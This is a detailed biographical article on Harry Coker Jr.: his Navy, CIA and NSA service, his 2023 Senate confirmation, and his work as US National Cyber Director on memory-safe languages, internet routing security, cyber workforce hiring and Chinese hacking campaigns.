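# Harry Coker Jr.: Navy officer, CIA and NSA executive, and US National Cyber Director

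## Navy, CIA and NSA career, 1980 to 2023

Harry Coker Jr. is a retired US Navy officer and intelligence executive. He served in the Navy from 1980 to 2000 and then in the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) until 2019. For his last two years at the CIA, he was on assignment as executive director of the National Security Agency (NSA). From December 2023 to January 2025 he was President Joe Biden's National Cyber Director, the Senate-confirmed White House official who advises the president on cybersecurity policy and strategy. Since February 2025 he has headed the Maryland Department of Commerce, the state's primary economic development agency.

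The CIA gathers intelligence abroad, much of it from human sources, analyzes it for the president and other policymakers, and carries out covert operations on the president's orders. The NSA, a Defense Department agency, intercepts and analyzes foreign communications and other electronic signals, and protects the government's most sensitive networks from intrusion. Both belong to the intelligence community, the group of federal agencies and offices that do intelligence work. The White House calls the NSA the largest of them in its biography of Coker. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Coker later led, is a White House office that Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cybersecurity policy across the government, and it does not collect intelligence.

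### The Navy, 1980 to 2000

Coker went to high school in Parsons, Kansas. At his confirmation hearing in November 2023, he described rural Kansas as an underserved community where he had not heard of the Naval Academy (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Nominations of Harry Coker, Jr., Jeff Rezmovic, and Suzanne E. Summerlin*, 2024). A Navy recruiter came to his school, and he took his first oath to the Constitution at 17. He graduated from the academy in Annapolis, Maryland, in 1980, in its first class to include women.

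Coker wrote in his *Written Statement of Harry Coker, Jr* (2023) that his interest in what people now call "cyber" began in high school, and that he had recognized its importance by graduation. He wrote this more than forty years later, as a nominee for a cybersecurity job, but his studies give it some support. He earned a master's degree in computer science from the Naval Postgraduate School in 1987, while still a junior officer. He also earned a law degree from Georgetown University in 1992, while still serving.

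Coker was a surface warfare officer until 1986 and then an engineering duty officer until he retired from the Navy, according to the Maryland Manual's *Harry Coker, Jr., Esq., Secretary of Commerce* (2025). Surface warfare officers run the Navy's surface ships. They stand watch on the bridge, lead the sailors who operate the engines, weapons and sensors, and compete for command of a ship. Engineering duty officers are technical specialists who oversee the design, purchase, construction, repair and modernization of ships and the systems aboard them. They work mostly ashore, in shipyards, laboratories and program offices, and give up the path to command at sea. The Navy generally wants them to hold a technical graduate degree, which is consistent with the computer science master's Coker earned the year after he changed specialty.

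Few details of Coker's individual Navy assignments are public, but he described two to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs when its chairman, Gary Peters, asked about his experience building organizations. In the first, his ship had received a new and unique capability, which he did not name. He had to set up the unit that would run it and work out procedures for operating and maintaining it, in cooperation with other naval platforms. Later he was on the founding team of the Department of Defense Space Architect, an office the Pentagon set up in the 1990s to plan its satellites and other space systems as a whole instead of service by service.

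Both jobs involved getting a technical system, or an office in charge of several, to work across organizational lines. Coker drew on that kind of experience again as a nominee, when he promised to use his background as a program manager to hold agencies to their deadlines, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Director nominee talks AI, collaboration at confirmation hearing* (2023). He left the Navy in 2000 as a commander, the rank below captain.

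### The CIA, from 2000

Accounts differ on when Coker joined the CIA. The White House said he spent seventeen years there before moving to the NSA in 2017, which puts his start in 2000. *Harry Coker, Operating Partner at C5 Capital*, a profile from the Potomac Officers Club, lists his start as 2002, in the Directorate of Science and Technology. The club is a membership group for government contractors, and its profile draws on his LinkedIn page.

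The same profile lists him on the management staff of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal health insurance agency, "for the intelligence community". This is almost certainly a misreading of CMS, which also stood for the Community Management Staff, a group that at the time helped the Director of Central Intelligence coordinate budgets and programs across the intelligence agencies. Both dates could be right if Coker began there and moved to the directorate two years later, though no official biography confirms this. It would also fit his statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that he helped set up a joint effort between the Defense Department and the intelligence community just after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

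His official biographies list leadership positions in three parts of the CIA, without dates. The Directorate of Science and Technology develops espionage technology such as sensors, surveillance devices and covert communications equipment. The Directorate of Digital Innovation, which the agency opened in October 2015, combines its work on cyber operations, data, computing and publicly available information. The Director's Area consists of the staff offices around the head of the agency. On an organization chart from the CIA (2007), they include the general counsel, the inspector general, congressional affairs and public affairs.

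Coker served as deputy director of public affairs at the CIA. According to the agency's *Public Affairs*, the head of the office advises the CIA director on media and communications and oversees daily dealings with the press, the public and the agency's workforce. The office's speechwriters help prepare speeches and congressional testimony for senior leaders, and one member of the media team works with the entertainment industry. The press staff aim to be as responsive as they can while protecting classified information and the sources and methods behind it.

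The only dates for Coker's public affairs post, 2013 to 2015, come from *CIA Office of Public Affairs*, an entry in the volunteer-edited database LittleSis. The entry lists him as the office's director, while the official biographies list him as deputy, so its dates are weak evidence on their own. They are consistent with the Potomac Officers Club profile, which places the public affairs post before his next known one.

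That post was director of the Open Source Enterprise, the CIA unit that collects and analyzes publicly available information, including foreign broadcasts, newspapers, websites and social media. Such material can be as useful as a secret report and is often quicker to get. The unit appears on the 2007 chart under its earlier name, the Open Source Center. In October 2015 the CIA renamed it and moved it into the new digital directorate. HSToday, repeating the White House's nomination announcement, places Coker's directorship inside that directorate and immediately before his NSA post, so he must have held it at some point between October 2015 and 2017. He could have taken over the unit before it was renamed.

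According to the White House, Coker was also part of a small, hand-picked team of senior officers who designed the CIA's organizational structure and operating model. The White House does not date the work, but its description matches the reorganization that CIA Director John Brennan announced in March 2015, which created the digital directorate and grouped spies and analysts into joint "mission centers". Coker told senators that he had helped restructure "a major organization" late in his civil service career. He concluded that leaders can hardly talk too much about why change is necessary and how everyone is involved in it.

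In his later CIA years, Coker also sat on the agency's Executive Diversity and Inclusion Council and had a key role in its Diversity in Leadership Study, which Brennan commissioned and the civil rights lawyer Vernon Jordan helped carry out. At the House Intelligence Committee hearing *Mission Imperative* (2019), Representative Terri Sewell said in her summary of the 2015 study that minorities made up about a quarter of the intelligence workforce and nearly 40 percent of the US population.

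Coker, a witness at that hearing, argued for diversity mainly on operational grounds. He recalled a program from a few years earlier against a "hard target" country, one that is especially difficult to gather intelligence on. He and his fellow Westerners could not fully understand the information they had. An officer whose cultural background was similar to the target country's happened to be available, understood some of the slang, and could explain it.

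### The NSA, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 Coker became executive director of the NSA on a joint duty assignment, in which an officer of one intelligence agency works temporarily at another. He remained a CIA officer during the assignment, which is why some accounts list seventeen years at the CIA and others nineteen.

The NSA's executive director is third in command, after the director, a general or admiral who also leads the military's Cyber Command, and the deputy director, the agency's senior civilian. The White House says that Coker helped both of them lead the agency, strategically and day to day. At a 2019 hearing, Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, introduced him as an official who helped lead "all areas of the enterprise" and represented the NSA's interests inside and outside the agency. Coker was representing the NSA at that hearing in place of its director, General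 Paul Nakasone, whom the committee had invited. Sewell complained that no agency head had appeared.

According to Coker's testimony, Nakasone had set workforce priorities of recruiting and keeping talent, developing it, and making the agency more inclusive. These priorities included six focus areas for diversity, each with a senior official as its champion. Coker championed the accountability of senior leaders. The other areas were fair personnel practices, accessible buildings and technology, recruitment, mentoring new employees, and finding future champions for the effort.

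He also told the committee that the NSA wanted 33 percent of that year's hires to be minorities and 40 percent to be women. By late May the figures were 31 percent and just under 40 percent, and he expected to meet both goals. The figures did not cover retention or promotion. Rita Sampson, the intelligence community's chief diversity officer, saw the most worrying gap in promotion, because the workforce was less diverse at higher pay grades.

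Delays in security clearances, which require background checks before people can handle secrets, were a problem across the government. Kari Bingen, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told the same hearing that the Defense Department's backlog stood at about 292,000 cases, down from more than 500,000 a year earlier. Coker said the process was not hampering NSA recruitment apart from the delays, but he conceded that some candidates could not wait. The agency was putting more resources into clearing people with certain skills and revising outdated procedures. It was also trying harder to tell applicants where they stood, and senior leaders received regular reports on candidates' progress.

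Coker judged women's progress into the NSA's leadership by the row of leaders' portraits in the agency's entranceway. Two were of women when he arrived in 2017, and six when he left two years later, according to the NSA (2020). He told the agency that he had not known the right number, "but I knew it had to be more than two". He suspected that women lacked exposure, opportunity and equal treatment, and was confident that competence was not the cause. The NSA published this favorable account to mark an award for his diversity work, and it does not separate his influence from the director's or from the effect of ordinary turnover. According to the account, he arranged quarterly briefings at which employee groups reported to the agency's board of directors, and he brought their representatives into the teams that helped write its strategy.

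Neither the hearing nor the award article covers his part in the NSA's main work, intercepting communications and defending networks, which is unsurprising for a secret agency. In his Senate testimony, he said he had visited and worked with the agency's center in Augusta, Georgia, several times. He also cited his experience with the Centers of Academic Excellence, a program through which the NSA sets standards for cybersecurity teaching at colleges.

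According to the White House, Coker's CIA work earned him the Presidential Rank Award, which goes to senior civil servants, and the agency's Don Cryer Award for diversity and inclusion (2016). The White House also says his NSA service earned him the National Intelligence Distinguished Service Medal, a medal from the NSA's director, and the intelligence community's equal opportunity leadership award (2020).

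He retired from government in 2019. The Navy Memorial's *Commander Harry Coker Jr. USN (Ret.)* credits him with forty-three years of service as a naval officer and intelligence executive, but his twenty years in the Navy and nineteen in the CIA, including the NSA assignment, add up to thirty-nine. The other four are probably his years at the Naval Academy, whose students are sworn members of the Navy. Including those years would also explain the "over four decades" of service in his statement to the Senate.

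### Outside government, 2019 to 2023

Early in 2020 Coker told the NSA that he might consult or practice law part time in retirement. He was already a senior fellow at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which works on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure such as power, water, hospitals and telecommunications. He kept that fellowship until 2023 and also became a research fellow in the national security and technology program at the University of Oxford's Changing Character of War Centre.

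Coker joined Biden's transition team in 2020, as The Washington Times (2023) mentioned when Biden chose him for National Cyber Director. According to the Potomac Officers Club, he worked on national security and foreign policy. He also confirmed to the Senate that he had done some projects for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, but he did not describe them.

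Much of his unpaid or nonprofit work was connected to the Navy and the CIA. According to Security Magazine, he served on the boards of the US Naval Academy Foundation, the US Navy Memorial, the maritime museum Historic Ships in Baltimore, and Dog Tag, Inc., which trains veterans and military families for work and business. He also sat on the editorial board of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal. He was president of the Central Intelligence Retirees Association, according to *Hon. Harry Coker*, a speaker's biography from ACG, an association for corporate dealmakers.

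Coker's commercial work was mostly advising companies that sell technology to governments or want to. He was an outside director of JSI Telecom, whose software helps police and intelligence agencies intercept and analyze communications. He also sat on the strategic advisory committee of Octasic, which makes chips and wireless equipment. He advised Veeam Government Solutions, part of a data backup company, and was on an advisory board for Microsoft's Azure cloud business from June 2021 to October 2022. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that he had also worked with start-ups that were developing a business case and looking for money.

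Coker also became an operating partner at C5 Capital, a London-based venture capital firm that invests in cybersecurity, space and energy security. An operating partner typically gives a fund experience and contacts and helps the companies it invests in. Defense Daily's *Biden Nominates Former Intelligence Official To Be National Cyber Director* reported that Coker had been at C5 for about a year when the president nominated him in July 2023.

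## Nomination and Senate confirmation, 2023

### The vacancy and Kemba Walden

The post of National Cyber Director was less than three years old when Biden chose Coker for it. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan panel on cyber defense that began work in 2019, proposed the post in March 2020, and Congress created it in a defense authorization act that became law on January 1, 2021. The commission's chairmen were Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican. CyberScoop's *Coker tells Senate committee that he’d follow ONCD’s current path* (2023) quoted King as wanting "one throat to choke", meaning a single official who would answer for national cyber policy.

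Congress also wanted a post that would outlast a change of president. Donald Trump had fired his top White House cyber adviser and eliminated the position, according to Nakashima and Starks's Washington Post story *Personal debts said to scuttle nomination of Biden's acting cyber director*. A president could not so easily abolish a job that existed by law. But Biden's White House had another senior cyber official, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technologies, who did not need Senate confirmation.

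The first director, Chris Inglis, was a former deputy director of the NSA. In late 2022 he told the White House that he would retire once he had delivered the National Cybersecurity Strategy, the administration's plan for US cybersecurity. At its request, he supplied criteria for the job and a list of recommended candidates. He left in mid-February 2023, about two weeks before the White House published the strategy. The vacancy lasted ten months.

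Inglis's deputy, Kemba Walden, became acting director. She was a lawyer who had spent nearly a decade at the Department of Homeland Security and three years at Microsoft. She oversaw the release of the strategy in March and its implementation plan in July. Inglis, King and Gallagher all endorsed her for the permanent job. King and Gallagher wrote to Biden in May that she could "seamlessly step into the permanent position today", according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *Cyberspace Solarium Co-Chairs “Extremely Concerned” About Vacant Cyber Director Role* (2023). They feared that further delay would hinder the strategy and lower the office's standing. Axios' *White House quiet on national cyber director choice, senator says* (2023) reported that in early June King was still complaining that the White House had told lawmakers almost nothing about its choice.

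The White House had decided, or was about to decide, not to nominate Walden. The Record broke the news in July in *ONCD acting director told she will not receive nomination*, but could not establish the reason, which one of its anonymous sources called "bullshit and nonsensical". Nakashima and Starks then reported that the reason was personal debt. One of their sources said officials had told Walden that her debts would give senators an opening to "give her a rough time". Walden said that she had withdrawn from consideration, but according to MeriTalk's *Walden Withdraws Consideration for NCD Nomination*, she did so after learning that she would not get the nomination.

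The White House declined to comment on its reasons. The debt explanation rests partly on anonymous sources, but Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the committee that would have handled the nomination, also said the White House had told him about the debts. He said he would support Walden if she changed her mind, according to SC Media's *Acting national cyber director out of contention for permanent role*.

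Walden's supporters thought her debts were a poor reason not to nominate her. A friend told the Post that Walden and her husband had a mortgage and school fees and paid their bills, and that a rule against such debts would reserve the job for the independently wealthy. A lawyer who works on presidential nominations had never heard of a candidate failing on those grounds, and thought it very unusual if she was keeping up her payments. Walden already held a security clearance, and investigators for those clearances check for debts high enough to expose someone to blackmail. The White House, however, was judging how a confirmation fight would go, and an official told the Post that vetting was meant to get someone confirmed.

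Coker was already going through that vetting. Five industry groups had asked for a nominee by the end of July, and Biden announced his choice late that month. In a statement carried by WisPolitics, King and Gallagher, who had wanted Walden, said they were relieved and called Coker "a natural choice". The criticism had been about the delay and the treatment of Walden, and neither man blamed Coker.

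### The hearing of November 2, 2023

Coker appeared before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs with two other nominees, for jobs at the Department of Homeland Security and a federal labor agency. The hearing lasted 79 minutes. Josh Hawley of Missouri was the only Republican who questioned Coker. James Lankford, the other Republican to speak, thanked Coker for a long private meeting that week and spent his time on the labor nominee.

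Coker mostly promised continuity. He called the strategy and its implementation plan "the roadmaps we need" and praised both Inglis and Walden. When Peters asked how he would assess ONCD's structure and help the young office mature, he described organizations he had helped build but did not say what he would change.

Coker said the strategy had two main aims, which were to move responsibility for defending cyberspace toward those most capable of it and to change incentives so that companies invest for the long term. He wanted technology companies to try to be "secure to market" as well as first to market. This is the idea behind "secure by design", under which manufacturers build in protection instead of leaving customers to add it. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked whether he would make sure that federal agencies bought such products. Coker said the government could encourage them but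 made no commitment on purchasing.

The implementation plan divided the strategy into 69 initiatives for about 18 departments and agencies, with milestones for each. Coker approved of this, saying, "If you cannot measure it, you cannot manage it." Rosen had also asked how he would get the initiatives the support and funding they needed. Coker replied that many governments and companies regarded the strategy as their own because it had drawn on more than 400 sessions with them, but he did not say where the money would come from.

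Coker wanted employers to stop requiring a four-year degree for every cyber job and to rewrite their vacancy notices and job questionnaires. He cited public estimates that the country had hundreds of thousands of unfilled jobs involving cybersecurity. He thought state and local governments had to lead the changes in education, with the Office of the National Cyber Director telling them what federal help was available. He also wanted to recruit in underserved communities, without lowering standards, and to reach people who had no interest in science or engineering. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked him to help implement a law that funds cybersecurity teaching at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Coker did not know the law but said it fitted the administration's workforce strategy well.

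Private companies own most critical infrastructure in the United States, and Rosen asked how ONCD would work with them. Coker said he had seen one-way government partnerships: "tell me what you know, and I will see you later". He compared companies to a combatant command, the part of the military that does the fighting, and ONCD to a command that supports it, but admitted that the analogy was imperfect. The Washington Times (2023) noted that federal cyber officials dislike military descriptions of their work with companies because they fear giving attackers a new reason to target civilian networks.

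Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked Coker about hospitals. The FBI director had told the committee that week that the bureau had helped stop an Iranian government-sponsored attack on Boston Children's Hospital. Coker said hospitals should carry less of the burden of defending themselves. He said federal agencies could give them credible, timely warnings and help them build and test their defenses, and ONCD's role was to make sure weaker organizations knew about the threats and the available help.

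Coker described a similar role for ONCD in elections. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked what kept him up at night about the 2024 presidential election. Coker said he was concerned with getting state and local governments, which run elections, all the support they needed. Other agencies could check how well those governments' systems would withstand an attack and share information about threats, he said, and ONCD would make sure the governments knew about these services. Blumenthal then asked whether ONCD had staff for outreach to the states. Coker said he had not yet met the whole office but was "very confident" that it did, based on its published strategies.

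Blumenthal was also the only senator to ask about artificial intelligence. Biden had issued a long executive order on AI three days earlier, and Blumenthal complained that the March strategy had barely mentioned the subject. He listed deepfakes, infrastructure security, the protection of AI models and foreign adversaries' use of AI, and asked what Coker would focus on.

Coker said that AI "has pros and cons". He said cybersecurity depends on so much data that analysts need AI to turn it into "actionable intelligence in a timely manner", and that AI "can and must support cybersecurity" in this area. On the risks, he said only that "there are other sides that we need to be concerned about". He admitted that he had not finished reading the executive order, which was over 100 pages long. His first impression was that it recognized the potential concerns, which he said had to be a focus along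 with the benefits. When Blumenthal asked what the order required of the director, Coker said that ONCD would have a seat on the White House Artificial Intelligence Council and named no other duty.

Coker said nothing else about AI at the hearing. He took a clear position on using it to analyze security data, but he named no risks and did not address any of the four that Blumenthal had listed.

Coker also answered written questions before and after the hearing, and the committee printed his replies with the transcript. Hassan said she would ask in writing about preparing for a "post-quantum world", in which adversaries might have quantum computers able to break much of today's encryption. Rosen planned to submit a question about her bill for a civilian cybersecurity reserve, which would let private-sector specialists serve the government part time. Hawley promised further questions for all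 three nominees.

### Hawley and the social media companies

Hawley used his time to ask about free speech, beginning with *Missouri v. Biden*, in which a federal appeals court had ruled against the White House and several agencies over their dealings with social media companies. He read out passages in which the court described how White House officials had asked platforms to take down posts and accounts, in one case "ASAP", and the companies had complied. Officials had also monitored the platforms' moderation policies, which the companies had changed to suit the White House. Hawley argued that the government had taken the corporations with the most control over speech in the world and "turned them into an arm of itself". He said that platforms had removed Missouri parents' posts about a petition on school mask rules at the White House's direction.

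Hawley said this was relevant to Coker's job because officials often cited cybersecurity as a reason for removing content, so a White House cyber director could become one more official pressuring the companies. The court had ruled at a preliminary stage of the case, and the Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2024, holding that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. It did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

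Hawley asked Coker whether the White House's conduct was wrong. Coker did not answer directly, saying that ONCD had no role in such matters and dealt with digital infrastructure. He did not promise to stay away from social media companies and said he would meet "whatever entity" could help make that infrastructure easier to defend. Asked next whether he would oppose using his office to censor people, he called himself a strong proponent of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and privacy. He said he saw no role for ONCD in restricting speech and personally did not believe in censorship.

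Hawley pressed Coker once more, asking him to refuse any instruction to threaten a company over its users' posts. Coker cited his oaths to the Constitution and said it had no stronger advocate. Hawley told him he "would be a breath of fresh air" in the Biden White House but later voted against him twice.

### The votes

The committee voted on November 15. Its chief clerk, Kilbride (2023), recorded the official result as 8 to 2 in *Business Meeting on November 15, 2023*, while news reports, including Nextgov/FCW's *Biden's cyber director nominee clears Senate committee* (2023), gave it as 9 to 6. The figures differ because the official one counts only the senators in the room, while the larger one adds five who voted by proxy, leaving instructions with a colleague. Blumenthal voted for Coker by proxy, and the Republicans Rand Paul, Ron Johnson, Lankford and Mitt Romney voted against him that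 way. Roger Marshall of Kansas, Coker's home state, was the only one of the committee's seven Republicans to support him.

Walden left ONCD two days later, and Drenan Dudley became acting director. On December 12 the Senate voted 59 to 40 to end debate on the nomination and confirmed Coker by the same margin, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, December 12, 2023* (2023). The Congressional Record's *Nomination of Harry Coker, Jr* (2023) shows that all 51 Democrats and independents voted to end debate, as did eight Republicans: Marshall and his fellow Kansan Jerry Moran, Bill Cassidy, Susan Collins, Kevin Cramer, Lisa Murkowski, Mike Rounds and Dan Sullivan. All 40 votes against came from Republicans, including their leader, Mitch McConnell. Another Republican, Todd Young, was absent but would have voted yes. The confirmation vote probably split the same way, since it came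 the same day and had the same total.

Fox News attributed the opposition to Republican fears that the director would strong-arm social media companies, but quoted no senator who gave that as a reason for voting no. Hawley was the only senator to raise the issue at the hearing, and he said he liked Coker's answers. Peters spoke in support of Coker just before the vote to end debate, and no opponent replied.

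The committee's votes suggest that much of the opposition had little to do with Coker. The six Republicans who opposed him in committee also opposed the other two nominees from his hearing, including the nominee for chief financial officer of the Department of Homeland Security. Coker took office on December 15, 2023.

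## National Cyber Director, December 2023 to January 2025

### What the director could do

Coker took over a small office with a broad mandate and almost no power to give orders. Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director*, the law that created his post, the director coordinates how federal agencies carry out the national cyber strategy. The director reviews their yearly budget proposals and tells agency heads whether the proposals fit the strategy. The director also leads preparations for the government's response to major cyberattacks and reports to Congress each year on threats.

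The law gives the director no authority over criminal investigations, military operations, diplomacy or intelligence work, and it leaves other agencies' powers unchanged. Coker therefore did not run cyber operations or issue regulations. After a ransomware attack on the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline in 2021, for example, the Transportation Security Administration wrote new security rules for pipelines. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, does much of the daily work of helping civilian agencies and companies defend themselves. According to Lawfare's legal analysis *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, the director's only independent power is to hire staff. The director can recommend changes to an agency's budget but cannot force the agency to make them.

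Coker's influence over cybersecurity spending depended on the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget and had agreed to set cybersecurity priorities jointly with ONCD. He discussed the arrangement on January 7, 2025, at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, where he gave a farewell speech and took questions from Mark Montgomery, the former executive director of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. In the transcript, FDD's *Cyber Strategies and Successes*, Montgomery said the commission had studied the fifteen years before Biden and found no case of OMB returning a budget because it spent too little on cybersecurity. He thought the new arrangement had worked for the government's own civilian networks, which now received over $13 billion a year. He was less satisfied with funding for agencies that help protect whole sectors,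 such as agriculture and education.

Coker's main task was to carry out the National Cybersecurity Strategy he had inherited. In May 2024 ONCD issued a second implementation plan with 100 initiatives, up from 69 in the first. He described the plan as transparent, accountable and evolving in a talk at Auburn's McCrary Institute, his former employer, according to McAdory's *National cyber director discusses National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2024). He later said the approach was working because more agencies had volunteered to lead initiatives in the second year. That shows agencies were willing to take part, but many components of the strategy were still not in place when he left, according to Defense One's *US has ‘a lot of work to do’ on network defenses* (2025).

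### Memory-safe programming languages

On February 26, 2024, ONCD published *Back to the Building Blocks*, a technical report urging software makers to use programming languages that prevent memory errors. In C, an old and widely used language, a program might reserve 16 bytes of memory for a user name. If an attacker enters 40 characters, nothing automatically stops the program from writing all 40, so the last 24 spill into the neighboring memory. If that memory holds the address of the program's next instruction, the attacker can replace it with the address of malicious code and take control.

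This error is a buffer overflow, one of the most common software flaws according to CS 161's *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*, a university textbook. Languages such as Rust, Go and Java check that data fits before writing it. They also manage memory in ways that prevent related errors, such as using memory after the program has released it.

In *Leaders in Industry Support White House Call to Address Root Cause* (2024), the Office of the National Cyber Director blamed memory errors for some of the best-known security failures, from the Morris worm of 1988 to the Blastpass exploit of 2023. It wanted manufacturers to fix the cause, since users can only patch one flaw at a time. It conceded in a fact sheet, *ONCD Rallies Industry, Academia, and Civil Society to Join Effort* (2024), that memory-safe languages are not feasible in some situations. In the report, the office also asked researchers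 for better ways to measure software security, a problem experts have worked on for decades.

The report drew on workshops and public comments and appeared ten weeks after Coker took office, so much of the work must have preceded him. He promoted it alongside Anjana Rajan, ONCD's assistant director for technology security. In his farewell speech, *Remarks* (2025), Coker said that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had since announced roughly a quarter of a billion dollars for technical work "aligned with" the report, though he did not show that the report had caused the spending.

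In June 2025, after the change of president, the NSA (2025) and CISA published their own guidance in favor of memory-safe languages. The NSA had already recommended them in 2022, so ONCD had added White House backing to existing advice from the government's security agencies.

### Internet routing

The internet consists of about 74,000 independently run networks. They pass traffic to one another using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each network announces the internet addresses it can reach. BGP has no built-in way to check that an announcement is true. A network can announce addresses that belong to someone else, by mistake or on purpose, and its neighbors may then send it traffic meant for the real owner. Attackers have used such "hijacks" to steal cryptocurrency and spread malicious software, though most incidents are accidents, according to the Office of the National Cyber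 Director's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024).

The roadmap, published in September 2024, promoted an existing remedy in which the holder of a block of addresses publishes a digitally signed statement naming the networks allowed to announce it. Other networks compare incoming announcements with these statements and reject any that conflict. About 70 percent of routes in Europe had valid statements, but the share was much lower in North America. ONCD blamed poor understanding of the risk and weak incentives, because the network that pays for the protection is often not the one harmed by a hijack.

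Federal agencies also faced a legal obstacle. An American network had to sign an agreement with the regional address registry before publishing its statements, and federal law did not allow agencies to accept some of the standard terms. ONCD led the drafting of an addendum that agencies could sign. It also set up a working group with CISA and industry, and made 18 recommendations to network operators and the government. Coker told a conference that day that the internet "was not built for security, it was built for convenience", MeriTalk reported.

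When it published the roadmap, the Office of the National Cyber Director (2024) expected agreements to cover more than 60 percent of the government's announced address space by the end of the year. In January 2025 Coker put the figure for civilian agencies at roughly 90 percent. This is the clearest measurable result of his tenure, but after completing an agreement, an agency must still publish its statements and other networks must check them. Those checks cover only the network where a route begins, so an attacker can still falsify the rest of the path. Biden's executive order of January 16, 2025, gave civilian agencies deadlines for completing the agreements and publishing the statements.

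### Cyber jobs without degrees

Coker put much of his time into the national cyber workforce strategy, which ONCD had published in July 2023. He visited a dozen states to persuade people that cybersecurity offered well-paid careers and did not require a four-year degree. In Pennsylvania's coal country he met a former 911 operator who had gone into the field after taking a call from a widow who had lost her life savings to fraud.

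At his confirmation hearing, he had promised to press employers about degree requirements. At FDD he called the requirements "proxies for skill" and said they would exclude many of the enlisted service members who defended military networks. He said he did not want to discourage anyone from going to college, but that many people could not afford four years of college and could learn the work in two years or less.

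ONCD worked with OMB and the government's personnel office to make federal agencies and their contractors hire based on skills, aiming to make the change for federal cyber jobs by summer 2025. Outside government, more than 180 organizations had made commitments under the strategy by January 2025, including pledges to hire more than 35,000 people and spend $110 million on training. Coker did not say how many people they had hired, or how many of those jobs would have existed without the strategy. He estimated that about 500,000 cyber jobs were still open.

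Skills-based hiring had support in both parties. In December 2024 Biden signed the Chance to Compete Act, which moved federal hiring in general from degrees toward tests of skill. The Trump administration kept that approach in its May 2025 hiring plan.

### Conflicting rules and software liability

A company that runs critical infrastructure may answer to several regulators, each with its own cybersecurity rules and reporting forms. When ONCD asked companies about this, one said that security chiefs spent 30 to 50 percent of their time on compliance. Coker said that companies in every critical infrastructure sector had responded, and that industry had complained about duplicate rules for years.

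ONCD could not harmonize regulators' requirements through coordination alone, because some regulators are independent agencies that the White House cannot direct in the usual way. The office therefore helped Congress write a bill to bring all the regulators together to agree on common requirements. Senators Gary Peters and James Lankford, who had taken opposite sides in the committee vote on Coker's nomination, introduced it in July 2024. The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate and expired with that Congress in January 2025.

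Coker said many people were disappointed but did not explain why the bill failed. It had bipartisan sponsors, and neither chamber voted it down. Its late start, in the summer of an election year, left little time to pass it. In June 2026, Frazier (2026) was still urging Congress, in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, to let ONCD keep agencies' rules from conflicting.

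The strategy had also proposed making software companies legally liable for careless security. ONCD held a forum of legal researchers at the White House and prepared a range of options but did not choose one. Coker told reporters that some companies were interested in liability for cases where a flaw in one firm's software lets attackers into another's systems. He left the decision to Congress and the Trump administration, which had promised less regulation.

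### China: Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

On January 31, 2024, six weeks into the job, Coker testified alongside the directors of the FBI, the NSA and CISA before the House select committee on China, which Mike Gallagher chaired. The hearing concerned Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had broken into American critical infrastructure. The officials believed the group was positioning itself to disrupt those systems in a future conflict.

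A year later, Coker said the hearing's main purpose had been to make the public aware of an "unacceptable risk". He said people take power and water for granted and can easily become complacent while an adversary is inside the systems that supply them. He added that "unacceptable" had to mean getting the intruders out, and that the government had been working on it for some time.

Later in 2024 the government disclosed that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had penetrated American telecommunications companies to spy on their customers. Anne Neuberger, at the National Security Council (NSC), gave the White House's main public briefings on the breaches. Coker's best-documented comment came two weeks before he left office, when reporters asked him about the challenges ahead. He mentioned the compromised telecommunications systems and said, "We have a lot of work to do. I can't sugarcoat that."

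He told Montgomery that the United States had to do better at deterring China, using diplomacy, economic pressure, intelligence and alliances. He emphasized "deterrence by denial", which means making defenses good enough that attacks fail. Some incoming Trump officials wanted to hack back. Coker thought the NSA and Cyber Command were already taking care of offense, and he did not want ONCD to take a larger role in it until defense improved.

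Coker considered state and local governments the "soft underbelly" of American cybersecurity. He said an attack on a small town's schools or hospitals might have no military value but could cause panic and make citizens lose trust in the government. He thought shared services would be part of the solution, and praised Rhode Island for signing up all its public schools, which have 136,000 students, for a free federal service that blocks connections to malicious websites.

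### Artificial intelligence

Coker mentioned AI once in his farewell speech, when he said the country needed partnerships to solve more of the hardest problems, "like the challenges posed by AI and quantum computing". He did not say what the challenges from AI were. At his confirmation hearing, he had said AI could be used to analyze security data.

His other speeches may have said more about AI. The White House archive lists at least fifteen from his time in office, six of them at colleges. Their titles mention regulation, school security and encryption that can withstand quantum computers, but not AI. He called the strategy "threat- and technology-agnostic", which may explain why he said little about AI. On that view, the same basic defenses protect a hospital whether or not an attacker uses AI.

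In its May 2024 report on the nation's cybersecurity posture, ONCD named AI as one of five trends shaping cyber risk, with both opportunities and dangers for defenders. The other four were threats to critical infrastructure, ransomware, attacks through suppliers, and commercial spyware.

Biden's order of January 16, 2025, issued four days before Coker left, treated AI mostly as a tool for defense. It described AI as a way to find vulnerabilities faster, detect more threats and automate some of the response. It ordered a pilot project to protect energy infrastructure with AI and a Pentagon program to use advanced models in cyber defense. To address the risks, it called for research into the security of AI-written code and required agencies to track flaws in AI systems as they do other software flaws.

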